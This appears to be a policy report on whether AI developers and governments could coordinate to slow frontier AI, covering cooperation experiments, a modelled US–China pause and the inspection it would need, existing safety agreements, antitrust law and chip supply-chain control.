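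Martínez-Martínez and Normann also held the incentives constant but found a large effect of group size. In their main experiment, people played 21 games in groups of two to nine and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Each game ended at random, after a minute on average. The weight on future payoffs needed to sustain cooperation was the same for every group size, and the actual weight was well above it. Even so, average cooperation fell from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine.

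They attribute the fall to uncertainty about what the other players will do. If each of the others has a 90 percent chance of starting out cooperatively, the chance that they all do is 90 percent in a pair but only 43 percent in a group of nine. Groups of two and three learned to cooperate more over successive games, while larger groups did not.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment is probably the better guide to long-term agreements, because Hanaki and Masiliūnas tested no more than four firms and used a fixed 20 rounds, so in theory even pairs had no reason to keep cooperating until the end. But players in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's larger groups couldn't see who had defected, whereas inspections under an AI agreement might reveal this.

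Developers can also talk to each other before they commit. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of two, four and ten. A model based on players' uncertainty about what others would do predicted when they would cooperate, but it no longer did so once they had an explicit way to coordinate. Negotiation may therefore remove some of the disadvantage of having more developers.

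The terms of an agreement matter too. In a further experiment, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let players choose any level of cooperation instead of only full cooperation or none. Cooperation fell sharply because small defections escalated. A promise to slow down "somewhat" could fail in the same way.

### Can a larger group achieve more in total?

Olson argued that larger groups fall further short of what would be best for them, but a larger group can do so and still achieve more in total. If members of a group of four contribute 5 each and members of a group of ten contribute 3 each, the smaller group provides 20 and the larger one 30.

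John Chamberlin argued in 1974 that Olson's conclusion holds when members have to divide the good between them, but that a larger group should provide more if each member can enjoy all of it. Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell made a similar argument in 1988. Chamberlin's reasoning holds only if members cut their own contributions by less than the others add.

*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) went further and showed that larger groups can be more effective even when they must divide the good. In its model, groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The result depends on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome. The table shows how often a group of 40 would beat a group of 10 in this model.

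| How a member's cost rises with its effort | Winners divide the prize | Each winner enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 20% | 50% |
| With the square of effort | 50% | 67% |
| With the cube of effort | 61% | 72% |

When people contribute time, each extra hour is often harder to spare than the last. Forty people can then give one hour each more easily than ten can give four. But if the group has to divide the prize, each member of the larger group is still worse off, because their share is much smaller.

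These replies are encouraging for safety research but less so for an agreement to slow down, because the developers that slow down can't fully make up for a leading rival that refuses to.

### What carries over to AI developers?

AI developers are much less equal than the firms in the simple cartel. Ivaldi and colleagues show that, in a cartel of two, the firm with the smaller market share *s* must put a weight of at least 1 − *s* on the next round. The same calculation works for larger cartels. A firm with 5 percent of the market needs a weight of 0.95, the same as one of 20 equal firms, because it has little to lose and could win nearly the whole market.

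Inequality therefore harms this kind of agreement, although in Olson's theory it can help a group provide a shared good. But the cartel formula exaggerates the threat from small followers, since few have enough chips to serve all the leaders' customers.

The number of developers matters more when cheating is hidden. Suppose that developers value each month's profit 3 percent less than the previous month's, and that a developer that cheats takes the whole profit until the others find out. Two equal developers could then keep an agreement if they detected cheating within about 22 months. The limit is 13 months for three developers and a little over three months for ten. Ten developers with good inspections could therefore keep an agreement that three would break without inspections.

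The threat of retaliation also depends on developers expecting future rounds in which to retaliate. If they see a 25 percent chance each year that one of them will gain an unbeatable lead, the weight they put on the next year can't be more than 0.75. With yearly rounds, that weight can sustain a cartel of at most four. Oye notes that governments rarely know which round will be the last, which helps them keep cooperating. An AI developer might see the last round coming before its rivals do, for example if its unreleased models had begun to speed up its own research.

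Oye's remedy is to divide a large deal into smaller ones. A buyer and a seller of a billion barrels of oil can trust each other more if they exchange oil and money in many instalments, since neither can gain much by cheating on a single instalment. Developers could similarly agree to a series of short-term limits, with inspections before each renewal.

Diffusion can weaken an agreement even before a new developer arrives. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that firms have less to lose from retaliation if they expect newcomers to take their profits anyway. Suppose that three equal leaders put a weight of 0.9 on the next year and need 0.67 to keep cooperating. If they come to see a 30 percent chance each year that followers will wipe out the benefits of cooperating, the weight falls to 0.63 and the agreement fails.

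## How long could a pause between two leading states last?

The United States and China could together pause frontier AI development, since every near-frontier developer is based in one or the other. But an agreement to pause would get harder to keep each month, because computing power would keep growing and either country could use it to advance in secret. In one worked example, a pause lasts about 19 months, or two to three years on better terms. These estimates rest on invented payoffs, and countries outside the agreement could shorten the pause.

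MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks as the follower catches up, so diffusion contributes less each month.

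Suppose that the gap is 100 points and the follower starts out covering 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But after six months it still has 31 points to go, and diffusion now adds only about 4 a month. If its own research continues at the same speed, the total time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month (0.133 here) and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops (3.9). The answer is twelve months, twice the original lag. In Gan's full model, the follower's research speeds up as its compute grows, so a δ of 0.106 is enough to give the same result.

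The twelve-month figure is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from these figures and calculated that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader, a share nobody has measured directly.

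A follower with as much compute as the leader, and no help from diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. This is less than its six-month lag because the follower has more compute now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

China probably lies somewhere between these cases. The follower in Gan's main example does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, but Bogaart and colleagues estimate that China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. Gan also tried followers that did more of their own research. One whose research matched about 7 percent of the leader's compute needed 9.1 months, and one at about 18 percent needed 7.6 months.

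### How the agreement expires

If both countries pause but continue their safety research, both become safer. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a race to 27 percent with a 12-month pause and 7 percent with a 24-month one. These figures depend on the danger ending everywhere once one country has AI that surpasses human scientists. If the other country's development stays dangerous after that, the chance of a catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

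Each country could still gain from a breakout, a secret advance past the frozen frontier. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, so it quadruples every year. Quadrupling compute only doubles research capacity, so that capacity doubles every year. The gap between the countries stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close it.

Whether the agreement survives depends on what inspection costs. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops paying when the chance of timely discovery reaches

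(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent.

The less time inspectors have, the more intensive their monitoring must be to reach 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't accept monitoring whose burden exceeds that gain.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | What is left of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
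| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. Different assumptions move that date a long way.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
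| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research matches 7 percent of the leader's compute | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research matches 18 percent of the leader's compute | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and no diffusion | never starts |

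Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable by making it safer. In Gan's model, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. The date for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, means something different from the other dates. After that month, too little of Gan's planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts anyway.

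The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing compute shortens that time too, the agreement may hold only until month 12.4.

### How much do the payoffs matter?

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The game also assumes a less dangerous race than the simulation does, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 80 percent. With the simulation's risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter a breakout. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement expires almost immediately.

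A 32 percent chance of discovery would also make many governments nervous. It removes the expected profit from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, lowering that to 50 percent would cost each country about 1.56 at the start of the pause, already more than the 1.5 it gains.

However, a breakout may be worth less than 3.2. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the final level of capability first. Cheating then benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence,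 and other researchers who expect spies to erase any lead. An agreement would last longer if governments believed these arguments. But Rendall and colleagues note that unjustified fears can also make states quick to act in a crisis.

### What would outsiders do to the clock?

Gan's model has only two countries. The estimates below extend its equations to others, so they are rougher than Gan's own results.

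A third country might be 19 months behind, about as far as Mistral was in July 2026, and have 1 percent of the leader's compute. It would catch up with the paused leaders in about 18 months if diffusion worked as well for it as for Gan's follower, and in about 35 months without diffusion. The actual time would probably be in between, since a country that had absorbed the leaders' advances so easily would not have fallen 19 months behind. Monitoring can't deter this country, because it never promised to stop. The two leaders would have to bring it into the agreement, cut off its chip supply or end their pause.

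An outside firm could arrive sooner. If it moved abroad when it was six months behind the frontier and had a tenth of the leader's compute, it would need about eight months.

An outsider can also weaken the agreement long before it catches up. Suppose its activity raises the risk of catastrophe during the pause from 10 to 15 percent, without making a race riskier. Each country's gain from cooperating then falls from 1.5 to 1.35 and cheating becomes more tempting, so the agreement expires around month 8 instead of month 18.9.

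Published research could have the largest effect. If better algorithms count as extra compute, and algorithms become four times as efficient each year, effective compute doubles every three months and the agreement lasts until month 10.9. A sudden advance would end it sooner. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. If a similar advance reached the follower on the first day of a pause, it would shorten the agreement by about 17 months, to less than two.

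### How two proposals treat outsiders

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. MIRI's draft treaty would stop development sooner, possibly for decades.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join first | United States and China | United States and China |
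| Who joins later | Countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain | Nearly every country |
| What they are offered | AI access, data centres and a share of the wealth | Security and access to AI infrastructure |
| Pressure on those who refuse | Little described | No AI chips, then sanctions, then disruption of their projects |
| Frontier training | Continues under shared limits, then pauses at the level of top human experts | Stops above 10^24 operations |
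| Algorithmic research | Companies publish it | Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence |

The treaty's limit would prevent anyone from training another model like Kimi K2.5, which took almost six times as much compute as the limit allows. The treaty would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations.

The two proposals give outsiders similar roles at first. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China can each veto the governing council's decisions, though they may admit other members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that other countries would be observers with little real voting power under Plan A. It describes their membership as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since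 no other country can do much with AI.

That is probably right for the first year and less safe to assume over ten years. It also gives other countries a reason to stay out. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) describes a choice they already face between depending on American or Chinese systems and being weak without them. Offering them access to AI makes them less weak but more dependent. A proposal from the think tank IFP would give some of them a larger role by having countries with national AI institutes help develop ways to verify an agreement.

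The proposals differ most on algorithms. MIRI would ban research on them because, as Barnett also argued, better algorithms make ever smaller clusters of chips dangerous. Plan A would have companies publish their research so that governments can see what is dangerous and agree to stop it. AI Futures Project also expects publication to discourage companies from doing capability research, since their competitors could free-ride on it. But whatever companies still publish would also help outsiders and secret projects.

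### Could a secret project get far?

Plan A relies on controlling chips instead. Inspectors would trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of the chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

In Gan's model, breakout takes only months because the follower can use its whole normal programme, including all the compute it adds during the pause. If inspectors limited the follower to 1.5 percent of its chips and kept that stock from growing, the same equations suggest it would need about 33 months to reach the frozen frontier. It would need just as long if it started two years into the pause, so the agreement would no longer weaken as legal compute grew.

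The hidden share therefore matters a great deal, and the evidence on it is mixed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Inspectors with China's permission might still find chips that evaded American export controls, but they can't easily tell how many are missing if they don't know the total.

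Compute that the agreement allows can also become dangerous if the agreement collapses. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in compute production, the same rate at which compute grows in Gan's model. After several years, both countries would have enormous data centres they could switch to training. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes a remedy in which each country could destroy the other's new compute, either by using remote kill switches or because the data centres are in third countries. For example, the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia, and China might build in Canada. The agreement would then need the consent of the outside countries that host them.

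### Secrecy and intrusive inspection

Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources spent on inspection, not the secrets that inspection reveals. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state that shows a rival enough to prove compliance can also show it how to do harm. If each government valued its lost secrets as highly as the money it spent on inspection, the monitoring cost would double, and the agreement in Gan's example would never start.

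Under MIRI's draft treaty, a developer would have to submit its code and data before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in person. The inspectors couldn't take data away, but MIRI accepts that sensitive information might leak. Plan A leaves companies with fewer research secrets to protect, though the country with the better algorithms gives up more by publishing them.

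A research ban means monitoring people as well as machines. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. It admits a government could abuse these powers, but considers this less dangerous than letting a company build superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people.

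Plan A is meant to avoid such measures by finishing sooner. Its long pause would still last about five years, from 2035 to 2040, well after every date in Gan's example. It would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, tighter control of new compute, or both.

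## Who has joined the agreements made so far, and who is missing?

None of the four main agreements on frontier AI safety limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the only companies to have led the frontier since 2023, have joined all four. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all publish open weights, are on none of the four membership lists. The agreements therefore include the leading developers, but not most of those who could make a dangerous capability widely available.

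### Who signed what

The table sorts the ten near-frontier developers of December 2026 by whether they joined each agreement.

| Agreement | Joined | Missing | What binds the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Their reputations |
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | An agreement among the firms |
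| EU code of practice, signatories in August 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, and xAI in part | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | The AI Act, which also covers firms that didn't sign |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Their reputations |

The Seoul commitments had the widest membership. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in South Korea, and four more joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. None of the other three agreements came as close to limiting development, but each company chose its own threshold and faced no penalty for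 ignoring it.

Signing an agreement didn't guarantee much. The evaluation nonprofit METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, and Z.ai, a signatory, was not one of them. A year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI gave it.

The Frontier Model Forum is a smaller group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members exchange safety information that outsiders don't get, so a developer such as xAI or DeepSeek may have to discover for itself a weakness that members already know about.

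Only the EU code is backed by a law. Companies that sign the full code promise to assess severe risks from their most capable models, protect those models from theft and report serious incidents. Signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not they sign. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

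Some of the missing Chinese developers have made safety commitments at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed commitments arranged by a Chinese industry alliance. These included setting up safety teams and testing their models for dangerous behaviour. So a developer's absence from Western agreements doesn't show that it would refuse every agreement.

### What the White House Accord requires

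On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
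2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord includes no penalties or new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of future laws. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices.

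Amodei and Trump's adviser David Sacks disagreed about what should come next. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The sixth signatory, Nvidia, sells chips to the other developers and is not a near-frontier developer itself. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recounts that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed a slowdown earlier that month. Nvidia earns more when developers buy more computing power, so it could sign an accord on audits much more easily than a limit on research.

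Gan argues that the accord does not change the incentive to speed up. In Gan's model, a laboratory's willingness to delay depends on the number of laboratories, the discount rate, the advantage of arriving early and the size of the prize, and an audit changes none of these.

Audits could still make safety research more productive, but the laboratories would use part of the gain to go faster. In the model, if laboratories learned 25 percent more from each month of safety research and kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each laboratory would still choose its own speed.

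This criticism concerns what the accord leaves out. Gan's model doesn't measure how well audits work, and good audits might catch dangerous flaws that companies would otherwise miss. Outsiders may have trouble judging whether they do, because companies don't have to publish the results.

### Proposals to go further

In their July 2026 letter, the employees went beyond company audits and asked for the tools to slow the whole frontier. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't name China or any other rival. It treats competition between countries as the same kind of problem as competition between companies, and asks the US government to support an international effort. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that laboratories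 should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

Amodei made a more detailed proposal in September. Frontier companies would first admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the call within a day, but Parekh notes that neither the US nor the Chinese government took it up.

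In November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains several of them:

- Companies would have to assess models they use only internally, since these can also go wrong or be stolen.
- The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process.
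- A model that reached a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers this to a cap on research compute because it rewards companies for making models safer.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

Unlike the accord, the last two measures would restrict speed directly. A US law of this kind could bind six of the ten near-frontier developers and all three leaders. It would have much less effect on the four Chinese developers, whose best models have recently come out only three to five months behind.

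Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping up pressure through its export controls. He rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also intends his five principles for other countries' laws.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that the proposal has no role for government and no means of enforcement. OpenAI's leaders also disclosed that the company had paused training of its most capable models in September.

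Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The plan's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders support AI legislation, though a bill would still face a sceptical president.

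### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI but haven't agreed to limit it. Their officials held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help keep an accident from becoming a crisis, and might build some trust, but it wouldn't restrict either country's developers.

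China has proposed much broader cooperation. In October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for all countries to have an equal say and supported a governance body under the United Nations. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. China's action plan that month also promoted open-source development and help for poorer countries. But in September 2025, the Trump administration told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

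Under these proposals, AI governance would work more like Olson's lobbying association, which welcomes every new member, than like a cartel, which must control every important producer. They would help spread the benefits of AI and the knowledge of how to use it safely. But a large organisation that also promotes open weights would be a poor place to negotiate limits on releasing them. A narrower agreement between the two governments could cover more of the field with fewer signatories, since Beijing can give orders to China's four near-frontier developers.

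### Safety measure or barrier to entry?

Supporters of small clubs want to use the influence that a few companies already have. Three laboratories can compare safety findings or admit evaluators without waiting for a treaty, and others may copy them. Amodei says hiring helps safety practices spread, because when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies become more interested in it.

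Critics doubt that the leading companies should write the rules. In September, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Sacks has objected that the lower compute threshold Anthropic recommends would burden smaller developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition could lead to the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that when Anthropic's chief executive asked everyone to slow down, the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

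The charge is plausible because a rule that makes AI safer can also protect the leaders. Amodei himself argued that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead. Some costs also fall more heavily on newcomers. Spending $50 million a year on audits and evaluators would take up 0.5 percent of a $10 billion budget but 10 percent of a $500 million one.

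In Gan's model, the common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff also makes a catastrophe far less likely. That payoff doesn't count what customers lose by waiting for better models. Customers might well support the rule too, given the lower risk, but the companies' support for such a rule doesn't show that it is best for everyone else.

The simplest version of the regulatory capture charge doesn't fit Amodei's plan well. The plan's waiting period for self-improving AI and power to block training would restrict the leaders first, and its capability thresholds exempt small developers whose models aren't dangerous. The risk of capture is greater later, when followers reach the same thresholds with less money for safeguards. It also depends on who sets the thresholds. Incumbents would find it harder to use an independent agency with public criteria against newcomers than a standard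 that the six signatories of the accord wrote in private.

### What competition law allows

Even companies with good motives can't simply agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices, without asking whether they have benefits. They judge most others under a *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

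Safety is a weaker defence against antitrust claims than it seems. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court would not accept the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would face the same problem if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is unsafe.

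Agreements to hold back technology have also led to prosecutions. In 1969, the US government accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so. EU law explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", unless they meet conditions such as giving consumers a fair share of the benefits. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but the legal form of their agreement would be similar.

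Sharing safety research carries less antitrust risk. Gan notes that US law judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the rule of reason, and suggests treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output. But Gan also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise competition concerns.

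Companies that want to coordinate on pace have three main ways around the problem:

- Congress could exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for such an exemption "a ruse".
- The government could supervise a voluntary agreement. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against competition claims for some agreements of this kind, and the government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.
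- A legislature or regulator could impose the limit itself. The companies would then be obeying a law, not making a deal, and competition law generally lets them lobby for it together.

A legal limit suits a growing field best because it also covers companies that would never volunteer. An exemption would protect companies that agree to slow down but would not restrain a rival that stays out.

### Do companies promise less because of their rivals?

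Several leading developers have safety policies that take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

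Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 similarly says that some measures only work if everyone takes them, so Google's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. DeepSeek's new policy similarly requires fewer precautions for a model once others have released stronger models.

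The more rivals a company has, the more likely at least one will release a high-risk system without adequate safeguards. Diffusion therefore makes clauses like OpenAI's more likely to take effect, even if the average developer is no less careful than before.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model if it couldn't ensure adequate safeguards, and began to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan justified the change to *Time* by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. But those competitors included OpenAI and Google, which had signed the same Seoul commitments as Anthropic, so the absence of some developers from the agreements was not the only problem.

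The absence of some developers from these agreements hasn't prevented every unilateral step. Anthropic has since let evaluators in and adopted its 14-day wait without a matching promise from any Chinese company. These measures are much less of a burden on Anthropic than stopping a training run would be, and they remain useful even if nobody else adopts them.

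## Can a few suppliers of chips hold many developers to a rule?

Even a developer that never signs an agreement needs chips, and far fewer companies make AI chips than build models with them. Those suppliers, or the governments that regulate them, could impose conditions on such a developer. US export controls show that this works up to a point. Only about a tenth of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to China, yet the best Chinese models have recently come out just three to five months behind the frontier. Chip controls are better at limiting who can lead than at keeping a particular capability from spreading.

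### From lithography machines to the cloud

Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that chip factories use to print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Advanced packaging then joins the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most finished chips go to a few companies that run enormous data centres and rent much of the capacity to others.

| Stage | Main companies | Their share | China's position |
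|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | All sales | Cannot buy the machines |
| Advanced processors and packaging | TSMC | Most processor capacity, nearly all packaging | Makes less advanced processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | Cannot yet make enough |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Over 90% of packaging and HBM used in 2025 | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's |
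| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025 | Chinese companies own just over 5% |

Epoch AI identifies processors, packaging and memory as the three main bottlenecks in making AI chips. TSMC dominates two of them, which is why *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) can describe these chips as the product of almost a single company in Taiwan.

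Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated while the number of near-frontier developers has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent by the end of 2025. It also reports that two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Anthropic's main providers are Google and Amazon, which also compete with it.

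China's own chips are a weak substitute. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Memory is the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of computing power could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

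### Who would have to cooperate?

Chips are made in stages, and a developer can't get them if every supplier at any one stage refuses to serve it. But a single willing supplier at that stage is enough to get around the others' refusal. If SK Hynix won't sell memory, for example, Samsung might. Control is therefore easiest where one company supplies a whole stage, as ASML and TSMC nearly do.

The companies have little reason to exercise this control. A supplier that turns away customers loses revenue while everyone shares the benefit, which is Olson's free-rider problem again. Their governments are more likely to exercise it, and there are few of them. The Netherlands regulates ASML, Taiwan regulates TSMC, South Korea regulates two of the three memory makers, and the United States regulates nearly everyone else in the table.

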